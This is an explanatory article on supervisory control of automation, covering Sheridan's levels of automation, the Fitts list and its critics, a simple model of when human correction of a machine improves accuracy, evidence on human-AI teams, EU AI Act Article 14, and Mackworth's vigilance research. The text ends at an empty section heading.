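# Supervisory control and mixed initiative: people who set goals for automation and monitor it

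## What supervisory control and mixed initiative mean

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for a machine and monitors it while it carries out the task moment by moment. Airline pilots work this way when the autopilot flies, as do power-plant control room staff and programmers who give a job to a coding agent, an AI program that writes and runs code. Mixed initiative is a related arrangement in which either the person or the machine may start an action, a question or a handover. Research on supervisory control began in the 1960s with the problem of how to operate a mechanical arm on the Moon from Earth.

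Cruise control in a car is an everyday example of supervisory control. Under manual control, the driver watches the speedometer and constantly adjusts the accelerator. With cruise control, the driver picks a speed, and a computer measures the car's speed, compares it with the chosen speed and opens or closes the throttle. The driver still watches the road and can brake at any moment. Under full automation, nobody in the car would choose the speed or stand ready to brake.

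Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, a primer for the US Army on air defence, use cruise control as their example of a machine that helps with something the person could do perfectly well alone. They also pass on a complaint by Thomas Sheridan, the MIT engineer who did most to shape this field, that laymen think of automation as all or nothing. Systems that leave an operator nothing to do are rare. ("Operator" here means whoever supervises the automation, whatever the job title.)

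### From joystick movements to goals

The first modern remote manipulators had no computers. Around 1945, Raymond Goertz of Argonne National Laboratory built mechanical arms that copied an operator's hand movements, so that people could handle radioactive material from outside a sealed cell. Sheridan recounts in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that motors soon replaced the arms' cables and linkages, and that closed-circuit television then let the operator sit at any distance.

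A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon and as long to return, so an operator on Earth moving a remote arm there sees the effect of a hand movement more than two and a half seconds after making it. An operator who keeps correcting from this delayed picture overshoots, notices too late, and overshoots the other way. Sheridan and Ferrell studied the problem in the laboratory at MIT (*Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, 1963). One way to cope is to move a little, stop, wait for the picture to catch up, and move again. This "move-and-wait" strategy keeps the arm steady but makes every job slow.

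William Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed working around the delay by putting a computer at the far end, letting it make limited decisions of its own, and supervising it "from home base". The operator sends a goal, and the remote computer makes the quick corrections. The delay remains, but it now falls between instructions, where a few seconds do little harm. Sheridan adds in his history that the scheme helps even without any delay, because an arm about to drop something may need a faster reaction than a distant person can give.

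By the late 1970s Sheridan's laboratory was developing an arm that an operator could instruct in this way. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator placed the gripper on the nut once and used buttons to enter a short program that told the arm to grasp, turn half a circle and pull. If the pull met more than a chosen force, the nut was still on its thread and the program went back for another turn; otherwise the nut was free. The operator did not steer the turning, but could take control at any time by pulling the control stick.

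### The supervisor's five functions

The term "supervisory control" comes from the way an office manager supervises staff. The manager gives general directions, and the staff turn these into detailed work and report back in summary. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report for the US National Research Council, applies this relationship to a person and a computer and divides the person's role into five functions. All five occur in an ordinary motorway drive.

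1. **Plan.** The driver judges that the road is clear enough for cruise control and settles on a speed.
2. **Teach.** The driver brings the car to that speed and presses the "set" button. (Sheridan and Hennessy write "instruct"; "teach" is Sheridan's word elsewhere.)
3. **Monitor.** The driver keeps an eye on the speed and the traffic, and nudges the setting up or down.
4. **Intervene.** A lorry pulls out and the driver brakes, which switches the system off.
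5. **Learn.** After a few trips the driver knows that the car holds its speed badly on steep hills, and plans the next drive accordingly.

These functions operate on different timescales. The supervisor makes small adjustments while monitoring, with hardly any delay. Returning to teaching after an intervention takes longer, as when the driver has passed the lorry and sets the speed again. Learning feeds into planning more slowly still.

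Sheridan's lists of steps vary. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) adds the step of discovering that the machine has failed or finished, which comes before intervening. Sheridan's later short statement in *Automation* makes that step the diagnosis of problems. The longer lists are better for thinking about accidents because an operator can watch a display the whole time and miss the failure, or see it at once and mistake its cause, and the five-step version has no separate place for either error.

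One person does not always perform all five. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open". The operator monitors and intervenes, but whoever designed the relays that close the door did the planning and teaching long before. In a nuclear power plant, even some of the intervening is automated. In an extreme emergency, electronic safeguards act first and the staff follow up. The staff manage less threatening faults entirely themselves.

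Sheridan and Hennessy define supervisory control in a strict sense and a looser one. In the strict sense, the computer must close a control loop by sensing the result of its own action and correcting for it, as cruise control does with speed. The looser sense also includes a computer that only condenses data for a display, or that expands one command into many detailed movements without checking the outcome. The two can look identical to the operator, since everything passes through the computer either way.

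In the usual layout, one computer takes the operator's commands and passes them to several simpler computers, each running its own machine. This allows one person to supervise many machines. The number that one operator can supervise effectively is called the fan-out.

### Levels and stages of automation

Most people who design partly automated systems describe the range from manual control to full automation with a scale that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles. The scale has ten levels, based on how much of a decision or action the machine takes on. The table paraphrases a later wording of Sheridan's, which Hawley and colleagues reprint.

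| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person does it all |
| 2 | Lists the full set of options |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out the recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it in time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
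| 10 | Decides and acts alone, without regard to the person |

The step from level 5 to level 6 is larger than it looks because, when an operator is distracted or asleep and doesn't respond, the system does nothing at level 5 but goes ahead with the action at level 6.

The scale measures different things at different levels. Levels 2 to 4 concern advice, 5 and 6 concern permission, and 7 to 9 differ only in what the person is told afterwards. The advisory levels are arguably not supervisory control, since Sheridan's 1984 paper distinguishes it from decision aids, such as a program that helps with medical diagnosis but takes no action itself.

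In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens addressed part of this confusion by splitting a task into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Ordinary cruise control is high on acting because it moves the throttle without the driver's approval. It is low on acquiring information because it measures the car's own speed but not the traffic. The driver still decides how fast to go.

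The Patriot air defence missile system has nearly the reverse profile in semi-automatic mode. Its radar and computer find and classify objects in the sky, so the first two stages are highly automated, but an operator gives the order to fire. Automatic mode automates the last stage too. Patriot units fired on their own side in the Gulf wars, particularly in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and Hawley and colleagues attribute this to misclassified tracks, a failure of analysis. An operator who makes the final decision can still approve the wrong shot if they rely on the classification on the screen.

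Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), in *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, combine both ideas into a single "degree of automation", which rises with the machine's authority and with how late in the four stages it works. This makes systems easier to compare but loses some of the detail that the stages added.

The main objection is that a scale of levels presents control as a fixed quantity, so that whatever the machine gains the person loses, and hides how much each depends on the other. Parasuraman and Victor Riley argued in 1997, in a passage that Hawley and colleagues take up, that automation changes what a person's work consists of, often in ways the designers did not foresee, rather than simply removing tasks.

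Trust is one example. Sheridan and Hennessy observe that an operator who distrusts a system may spend much extra time checking its low-level functions, and beyond some point will prefer to do the job by hand. This depends on how trustworthy the system seems, whatever its actual record. So two control rooms with the same equipment at the same level can divide the actual work quite differently, depending on what the displays show and what the operators have come to expect, neither of which is in the table.

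In an exchange with the automation researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models of levels and stages of automation may fail to describe how operators behave in complex real systems, and that the models' predictions differ from observations. Designers can still use the levels to identify who has the authority to act and what will happen if the operator does nothing, but the levels are a poor guide to how well the operator will cope.

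### Mixed initiative

Function allocation means deciding which parts of a job go to people and which to machines. Traditionally, a designer does this once, before anyone uses the system, perhaps with the help of the 1951 Fitts list, which compares what people and machines are each good at. The division then stays fixed, as when cruise control holds the speed and the driver steers.

Sheridan distinguishes two ways a person and a computer can work on the same job, which Hawley and colleagues compare. In shared control, both work at once on different parts, and the designer has to decide who does which. In traded control, one hands the whole task to the other, and the difficulty is deciding when the computer should get control and when the person should take it back. Sheridan also mentions a cooperative form, where one begins an action and the other refines it.

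Mixed initiative leaves those matters partly open until the work is under way, and lets either the person or the machine raise them. With ordinary cruise control, the driver starts every interaction. A mixed-initiative car might detect fog and propose a lower speed, ask whether the driver wants to leave at the next exit, or request that the driver take the wheel. The driver can also ask the car why it slowed or hand the steering back to it. A takeover is the passing of control from the machine to the person, and under mixed initiative either of them may begin it.

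The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, an early aircraft system, had some mixed initiative. Hancock and colleagues report that it let pilots of the Apache attack helicopter negotiate with the software over which flight tasks each would handle. They present it as a case of adaptive automation, where the allocation of tasks changes during the work to suit the operator's load or the situation. Adaptive automation and mixed initiative overlap, but a system that reassigns tasks based on the pilot's heart rate, and gives the pilot no way to propose or refuse a change, is adaptive without being mixed-initiative.

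Mixed initiative is also hard to place on the ten levels. A machine that asks for approval is at level 5, but there is no level for one that asks what the person is trying to achieve, because that question comes before there is any action to approve. Unlike cruise control, a machine that may speak up at any time also needs a way to judge whether an interruption is worth the person's attention.

### Situation awareness

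Whoever starts the exchange, the person needs to know what is going on to answer sensibly. Researchers call this situation awareness and usually use Mica Endsley's definition, as Hawley and colleagues do. It has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. For example, a driver on cruise control perceives brake lights ahead, understands that the gap is closing because the car is still holding its set speed, and projects that the gap will be gone in a few seconds. A driver who is thinking about something else often perceives the brake lights without understanding that the gap is closing.

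Automation does not remove the need for any of this, and it can make all three levels harder to reach. The lower layers of a supervisory system run largely by themselves and send the operator a summary. Sheridan and Hennessy note that this separation can be efficient in normal conditions, but that in abnormal ones the operator can find it very difficult to work out what state the system is in. The operator then has to check the details behind the summary when there is least time to do so.

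Hawley and colleagues sort the problems of the supervisor's role into two groups, loss of situation awareness and decay of skill. The vigilance decrement, a decline in the detection of rare signals over time on watch, directly impairs perception. The out-of-the-loop problem is broader, because after the machine has been doing the work for a while, the person is worse at both noticing a failure and handling it. Skill fade, the loss of an ability through lack of practice, takes longer to develop, and operators may not discover it until they have to take over from the machine.

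## The 1951 Fitts list and the argument from different strengths

The usual reason for putting people in charge of machines is that each is good at what the other is bad at. The best-known statement of these differences is the Fitts list, eleven comparisons in a 1951 report on air traffic control edited by Paul Fitts, a psychologist at Ohio State University.

### The report and its eleven statements

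The US Air Navigation Development Board was planning future air traffic control equipment and wanted to know what research on people should go with it. Ten psychologists visited control centres, surveyed sixty controllers and wrote a first draft in ten days in August 1950. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) is mostly a research programme on topics such as displays, radio speech and airport lighting. The Fitts list takes up part of one of its 84 pages.

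The Fitts list came from an attempt to forecast what controllers and pilots would do in a future system. Fitts and colleagues saw four possibilities. Control might become fully automatic, leaving people to build and maintain the equipment. It might be automatic, with a person monitoring it and ready to take over in an emergency. Machines might do most of the work while people kept certain critical functions. Or people might stay in control, with better displays and computers to help them. To choose among these, the group compared what people and machines could do.

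| People appeared better at | Machines appeared better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part when needed | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
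| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

The rows do not pair up, and the evidence behind them varies. Some of it is everyday observation, for example that the eye can see a match flare 15 miles away on a dark night and that people recognise their own car in any light and under any amount of dust. Some comes from experiments. Pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented in the air took about a second and a half to start levelling the aircraft once they could see their instruments, and an autopilot would have reacted much sooner. Fitts and colleagues admitted that some of their statements were little better than informed opinion. They compared people only with "present-day machines", since nobody could foresee what engineers would build later.

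### People as monitors

Fitts and colleagues advised great caution about automatic control with a person watching over it. Their list might seem to favour this arrangement, because it credits people with the judgment and improvisation that emergencies call for. But they wrote that people in jobs with long periods of inactivity become inattentive and bored and sometimes fall asleep. They cited the wartime researcher Norman Mackworth, whose experiments the next section describes.

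To decide sensibly in an emergency, a controller has to know where the aircraft are and what they were doing shortly before, so an alarm that wakes the controller would not be enough. The controller has to follow the traffic the whole time, and monitoring is "one of the worst kinds of work situations" for keeping anyone alert.

The group suggested reversing the arrangement so that machines monitor people. For example, equipment could prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of air. Railways had long done something similar, leaving people to keep the trains moving and relying mainly on automatic signals to prevent collisions. The group also thought operators should have active and interesting work, partly because a pilot who depends on the autopilot may lose the skill of flying by hand.

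Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee responsible for the report, expected readers to dispute its claim that people are poor monitors, and wrote in the foreword that research could settle the question. Fitts and colleagues noted that people did monitor electrical substations, and they listed their view as a hypothesis to test in power plants and military lookout posts.

### The argument in steps

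The argument from different strengths needs more than the list. Written out in full, it goes roughly like this:

1. People perform some functions better than machines do, such as judging and improvising, and machines perform others better, such as calculating and repeating.
2. A system works best when each function goes to whichever performs it better.
3. A designer can move a function from person to machine without changing the rest of the person's job.
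4. Setting goals, monitoring and stepping in depend mainly on human strengths, while moment-by-moment control depends mainly on machine strengths.
5. Therefore people should supervise, and machines should carry out the task.

The 1951 report supports the claim that people and machines have different strengths. It also contains strong evidence against counting monitoring as a human strength, which anyone who cites the list in favour of a human monitor leaves out. A defender can reply that supervisors also plan, teach the machine, intervene and learn. That is fair, but it supports a different division of labour, in which people plan and decide while a machine monitors.

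### Jordan: complementary, not comparable

In 1963, Nehemiah Jordan accepted that the facts in the various versions of the list were correct, but objected to using a comparison to divide the work. De Winter and Dodou (2011) set out his reasoning in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. To compare a person with a machine, a designer has to describe the person's work in a machine's terms, such as speed, force and error rate. But if the work can be described that way, an engineer can eventually build a machine that does it better. A designer who keeps comparing will therefore "design the man out of the system", whether or not anyone intends it.

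Jordan proposed instead that designers treat people and machines as complementary. People are flexible but inconsistent, and machines are consistent but inflexible, so the designer's job is to make each compensate for the other's weakness. This differs less from the Fitts list than it seems to, because it still compares people with machines, and de Winter and Dodou count Jordan's formula as a shortened Fitts list.

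Fitts himself had reached a similar conclusion. In 1962 he argued that if psychologists understood how a person performs a function, they would have a mathematical model that engineers could use to build a machine that performed it at least as well. On this view, the human column lists only the functions that psychologists could not yet explain. He wrote that he had fallen into a trap by making a list at all, and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

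De Winter and Dodou answer that the human column lists abilities nobody could describe mechanically, such as inductive reasoning, so the comparison never reduced people to machines. This reply is weaker now that machine learning has produced programs that recognise faces and draw general rules from examples, before psychologists had explained how people do it. Fitts and Jordan both wrongly assumed that an exact description had to come first. But Jordan's prediction that comparison would keep shrinking the human share looks better now than it did in 1963.

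### Dekker and Woods: the job itself changes

Dekker and Woods (2002) raise a different objection in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"). They dispute the idea that a designer can swap one part of a job and leave the rest alone, and call methods that rely on it "substitution-based". Like Parasuraman and Riley, they argue that automation changes the work itself, so people have to adapt their skills and routines. They also reject the premise that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses, because using a computer's strength creates new human strengths and weaknesses. They argue that designers should ask how to make people and automation "get along together" instead of asking who does what.

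The 1951 report contains a good early example. Control centres had installed new boards for tracking the progress of flights. Assistants had learned the job by watching the controller use the old boards, but in most centres the new ones stood where they couldn't see what the controller was doing. Assistants therefore learned less and could help less, and Fitts and colleagues thought the aviation authority might soon have to open special schools. Nobody had decided to take training out of the control room, and a list of functions would not have shown the loss because being visible to the assistant was never anyone's function.

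In a paper on the "ironies" of automation, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) made the related observation that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves the operator with whatever tasks the designer could not think how to automate. Those tasks need not match anybody's strengths.

Dekker and Woods's position has a practical weakness, because an engineer building a control room has to decide whether software or a person will close a valve, and "make them get along" doesn't decide it. De Winter and Dodou report a similar reply from Gavan Lintern, who held that nobody who wants to work with engineers can seriously give up function allocation. They add that theories of cooperation are hard to test because they make few predictions that could turn out false. A designer can accept both points by making a first division of the work and then observing how it affects the people, although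 this takes far longer than consulting a table.

### The defence of the list

De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory meant to explain how designers divide work, and they deny that it was ever a step-by-step method. They judge it by whether its assumptions are plausible, whether its explanation fits what is known, and whether it is understandable, simple, able to describe existing systems and able to extend to new ones. More elaborate methods, including some that calculate an operator's workload from moment to moment, tend to apply only to narrow tasks and often have not been tested outside the laboratory. The list is crude, but it captures what De Winter and Dodou consider the main regularity of automation, that designers automate a function when the machine does it better and otherwise have little reason to.

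There is a good case that the Fitts list describes how work is divided in practice. In most control rooms, computers collect data and run the routine control loops, while operators diagnose faults and plan. But this only shows how designers allocate tasks, and they may allocate them badly. The rule "automate what machines do better" is also close to a truism, because it would hold whatever strengths the list gave to people and machines. If machines became better at judgment, the rule would still hold, but it would no longer give people the supervisor's role.

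De Winter and Dodou's defence is strongest for the report as a whole. They show that the report warned of poor monitoring, lost skill and people taking over without understanding the situation well enough, all problems that later writers presented as new. Neither side has produced much of a working method, though. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, found little progress in balancing roles between people and computers more than 60 years after engineers had recognised the problem.

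### The human column in late 2026

De Winter and Dodou conceded in 2011 that computers could beat people at chess and, under some conditions, at recognising faces and reading lips. They still expected operators to keep track of the overall situation by perceiving patterns, improvising and reasoning inductively. Those three abilities now distinguish people from machines less clearly.

Electronic sensors can register single particles of light, so the ability to see a match at 15 miles no longer gives people an advantage over machines. Image and speech models recognise objects and words in poor conditions, although they can fail on inputs that no person would find difficult. A coding agent that hits an error tries another approach, which is improvisation in the 1951 sense. Language models can recall relevant facts from enormous amounts of text, but they sometimes supply false ones just as fluently.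 Machine learning is a form of induction, and AI systems now prove mathematical results that people had failed to prove.

Judgment is harder to assess because the word has several meanings. Fitts and colleagues meant the ability to handle a situation by drawing on similar but not identical experiences. A trained model does that whenever it deals with a case that was not in its training data. If judgment means deciding what a system is for, or whose interests should give way, the question is partly about who has the authority to decide, and comparing performance will not answer it.

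The list's description of machines is also out of date. Fitts and colleagues took for granted that a machine would do the same thing every time, as machines did in 1951. A language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, and it may make mistakes in a long calculation unless it uses an ordinary program to do it. People who supervise such a system therefore cannot rely on it to be consistent.

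So the argument can no longer rest on people being better at a fixed set of abilities. There remains a more modest version, which requires only that a person catch enough of the machine's mistakes without adding too many of their own.

### When correcting a machine helps

How many is enough depends on how good the machine already is. Suppose a machine is right with probability *a*. A supervisor corrects a share *c* of its errors and spoils a share *f* of its correct outputs, by overruling it when it was right. Together they are right with probability

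*a*(1 − *f*) + *c*(1 − *a*).

This is higher than *a* only if

*c*(1 − *a*) > *fa*.

The left side represents the errors the supervisor repairs, and the right side represents the correct outputs the supervisor spoils. If a machine is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, a supervisor who spoils 5% of the correct outputs ruins 45 and must repair more than 45 of the 100 errors to improve the overall result, so *c* must exceed 0.45. If the machine is right in 990 cases, a supervisor who spoils only 1% of the correct outputs still ruins 9.9 on average. There are only ten errors to repair, so the supervisor must catch more than 99% of them.

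| Machine's accuracy (*a*) | *c* must exceed, if *f* = 0.01 | *c* must exceed, if *f* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | Impossible |

In this model, a person who is less accurate than the machine can still help. Suppose a supervisor ignores the machine and always substitutes their own answer, which is right with probability *h* whether or not the machine was. Then *c* equals *h* and *f* equals 1 − *h*, and the pair is right exactly as often as the person alone. For the pair to do better than either would alone, the supervisor has to step in mostly where the machine is wrong. A programmer who approves every action of a coding agent has the opposite problem, because they never step in and both *c* and *f* are zero.

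The model weights all mistakes equally, which is often unreasonable. An aircraft may burn some extra fuel if an air traffic controller wrongly overrules a safe instruction, but a missed conflict can kill everyone on board. If *M* is the harm from a missed error and *S* is the harm from a spoiled output, the condition becomes *c*(1 − *a*)*M* > *faS*. With *a* = 0.99, *f* = 0.01 and a missed error 100 times as harmful as a spoiled output, the supervisor needs to catch only about 1% of the errors. This is probably the best argument for keeping a person watching a very accurate machine, provided that the supervisor's own mistakes do little harm.

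A machine that is 99% accurate on average may fall to 50% when a sensor breaks or conditions change, and then even a mediocre supervisor is valuable. But *c* is unlikely to stay constant as machines improve, because people who rarely see errors get little practice at spotting them.

Accountability and legitimacy are two other reasons for human control, and neither depends on people being more accurate or more capable than machines. A person can explain a decision and face a penalty for it. A defendant may also have a fair claim to a human judge, even if software would make fewer mistakes. Both reasons require the person to have real control, because an overseer who cannot detect errors takes the blame for decisions made by someone else's machine.

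### Evidence from 106 experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and gave 370 separate results. They used Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference as a number of standard deviations, to compare results measured on different scales. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

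On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64). A hospital that adds AI advice may therefore see its doctors improve and never find out that the software would have done better without them. The comparison with the better of the two is demanding, though, because it assumes that somebody knows in advance which one that is.

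The average combines two opposite effects. When people were better than the AI, the two together outperformed either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding people made performance worse than the AI's alone (*g* = −0.54).

One team found both outcomes in experiments with the same design and equally accurate AIs. At detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. At classifying pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. In terms of the model above, the people classifying birds must have repaired at least 63% of the AI's errors, while those judging reviews must have spoiled at least 5% of its correct answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine, which would explain the pattern, but they did not test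 this hypothesis.

The kind of task also mattered. The combination of person and AI did worse than the better of the two alone when people chose from a fixed set of options (*g* = −0.27), and did better when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19). The gain is based on only 34 results and could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no reliable difference.

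These experiments test the argument from different strengths only indirectly. In more than 95% of the systems, a person received the AI's output and made the final decision, so both did the whole task. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the work to the person and the AI in advance, as the Fitts list would suggest. Their average effect was positive (*g* = 0.22), but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be negative or strongly positive.

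Even so, in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone says that combinations work best when each party does what it does better than the other. Vaccaro assigns context and emotional intelligence to people and repetitive, high-volume or data-driven work to AI. This division is nearly a new Fitts list, and the meta-analysis only weakly supports it.

### Learning, feedback and a later test

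The participants in most of these experiments had little chance to become good supervisors. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of 30 trials and no practice. Only ten studies told participants whether their answers were right. Without that feedback, a person can't learn where the AI tends to fail.

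Results were better with feedback (*g* = 0.12) than without it (*g* = −0.17), though the evidence for a difference is tentative. The contrast was clearer when the AI also explained its answers, with a gain of 0.30 when people got feedback and a loss of 0.31 when they didn't. Plausibly, people find an explanation persuasive whether or not the AI is right, and learn when to resist it only from feedback. But the gain is based on 24 results, and its interval includes zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so those that offered it may have differed in other ways.

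Feedback is also hard to arrange in some of the jobs where supervision matters most. A recruiter who overrules a program and rejects an applicant will probably never learn how that applicant would have performed.

The experiments in the meta-analysis all predate the AI models of 2026. If AI now beats people at more of the decisions tested, the split by relative skill suggests that human involvement would lower accuracy more often than it did in those experiments. This is an extrapolation, and training supervisors properly might offset the loss.

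*Fitts' List Revisited* (Mol, Prendergast and colleagues, 2025) tested divisions of labour fixed in advance. Twenty-six people used a tool mounted on a robot arm to remove simulated damage from a surface. The job had two parts, positioning the tool and pressing with the right force, and each participant tried all four ways of dividing them between person and robot. The Fitts principle suggests that the person should position the tool and the robot should press. That arrangement led to less damage from overworking the surface than the reverse, with no difference in speed, and participants found it less frustrating.

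It did not beat working by hand on speed or damage. In the fastest arrangement, the robot did everything while the person watched for errors that the experimenters had planted and pressed a button to stop them. People in that role reported feeling less useful and less engaged. The session was short, and Mol and colleagues had tuned the robot to work close to the limit of human performance, so the result is weak evidence about a full shift in a factory. They note that fully autonomous sanding systems often struggle to adapt there. The experiment does show that a Fitts-style split can be better than its opposite without being the best arrangement available.

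### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law now requires the human oversight that the argument calls for in a large class of AI systems. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI to build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's summary of recent changes to the Act.

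The article expects a good deal of the overseer. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable that person to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice against other available evidence;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
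- stop it safely.

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other bodily features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

None of this applies yet. Under the European Commission's original timetable, most high-risk rules would have started in August 2026 or August 2027. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Lewis Silkin reported in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new date for the uses listed above is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. AI in products already covered by EU safety law has until 2 August 2028.

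In the terms of the earlier model, Article 14 gives overseers the means to correct errors but sets no minimum for *c* and no limit on *f*. A company could comply by providing a well-trained overseer, clear displays and a stop button, yet the overseer and software together could still do worse than the software alone. The requirement to stay aware of automation bias is particularly optimistic, because overseers can know that they tend to trust a machine too much without knowing which of its answers are wrong.

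Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, made a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), two years before the EU adopted the Act. Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He argued that the policies also do harm, because they make flawed algorithms look safe enough to adopt and let agencies and vendors shift the blame for mistakes onto the human overseer.

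Green would put the burden of proof on government agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public would be able to review both. Agencies could still use human overseers, but somebody would have to measure how many errors they catch and how many they add before the system goes into use.

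## Mackworth's clock test and the decline of attention on watch

A wartime problem led psychologists to begin measuring how much a watcher misses. During the Second World War, British aircraft flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay while an observer on board watched a radar screen for the small blips that German submarines produced. The observers were well trained and motivated, yet they missed more blips the longer they watched. In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth, a psychologist in Cambridge, to find out why. His experiments, published from 1948, were the first to show this decline, known as the vigilance decrement, in a laboratory. Fitts's group relied on them when it advised against using people as monitors.

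### The clock test

Mackworth reduced the observer's job to watching a pointer on a blank dial. The pointer jumped 0.3 inches once a second, but occasionally it jumped 0.6 inches instead (See, 2014, *Vigilance*). The subject sat alone for two hours and had to press a key after each double jump. Only 12 of the 1,800 jumps in each half-hour were double.

*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter written for the US Army and published by the National Academies Press, reports that subjects' accuracy fell by about 10% after the first 30 minutes and then declined more gradually until the end of the test. Later experiments with other tasks found a similar pattern. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurs in the first 15.

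Mackworth got the same result with a simulated radar screen, and again when subjects listened for a tone that lasted slightly too long. *Perception and Communication* (Broadbent, 1958) reports that the Royal Air Force then checked its records of submarine sightings and found a similar rapid drop after the start of each watch. The records are weaker evidence than the experiments because nobody knew how many submarines the observers had missed, but they make it unlikely that the decline was peculiar to watching a clock.

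Mackworth also tried to prevent the decline, with mixed success.

| What Mackworth changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Two people took alternate half-hours | Performance stayed roughly level |
| He telephoned after an hour and asked the subject to do better | Full recovery, which wore off after another half-hour |
| A loudspeaker told subjects whether they had caught or missed each signal | No decline in two hours |
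| Subjects took benzedrine, an amphetamine | No decline |
| Subjects took dummy tablets | The usual decline |
| He told subjects to be especially vigilant when a pointer reached a certain part of a map | The usual decline |

The telephone call is the most informative of these. Because it gave the subject no rest, it shows that the subject could still see a double jump after an hour, whatever else had gone wrong. Benzedrine had the most direct influence on wartime practice. According to the MRC Applied Psychology Unit's *Progress Report* (1946), Mackworth and a colleague tested it for all three armed services, which led to agreed rules for its use.

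### Signal detection theory

A watcher can miss a signal because it looks like everything else, or because they half-notice it and aren't sure enough to report it. Misses alone can't show which happened, so signal detection theory separates the two causes by also counting false alarms, which are reports of a signal that wasn't there.

The theory assumes that every event gives the watcher some amount of evidence that it is a signal. The amount varies from one event to the next, so ordinary events form one bell curve and signals form another, further along, that partly overlaps it. The watcher reports a signal whenever the evidence passes a threshold called the criterion. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. If *H* is the share of signals the watcher reports (the hit rate) and *F* is the share of ordinary events they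 wrongly report, then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The criterion is *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]. Zero is neutral, and a higher number means more reluctance to report.

Suppose a watcher's hit rate falls from 85% to 70% during the watch, and the false alarm rate falls from 2% to 0.6%. The last two rows of the table apply the earlier and later rates to half an hour of the clock test.

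| | Early in the watch | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 85% | 70% |
| False alarms | 2% | 0.6% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.04 + 2.05 ≈ 3.1 | 0.52 + 2.51 ≈ 3.0 |
| Criterion (*c*) | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| Signals missed, out of 12 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| False reports, out of 1,788 ordinary jumps | 36 | 11 |

The watcher now misses twice as many signals but can tell them from ordinary jumps almost as well as before. If sensitivity had stayed the same and the criterion had moved just far enough to bring false alarms down to 0.6%, the watcher would have missed 28% of the signals. So about 13 of the 15 percentage points added to the miss rate come from reluctance to report.

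This may be reasonable. The watcher misses about two more signals per half-hour but makes 25 fewer false reports, which is better overall unless a miss is more than about 14 times as harmful as a false report. A miss probably is that harmful when the watcher is hunting submarines. The remedy then would be to ask for doubtful sightings as well as certain ones, and a sharper screen might make little difference.

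### When sensitivity also falls

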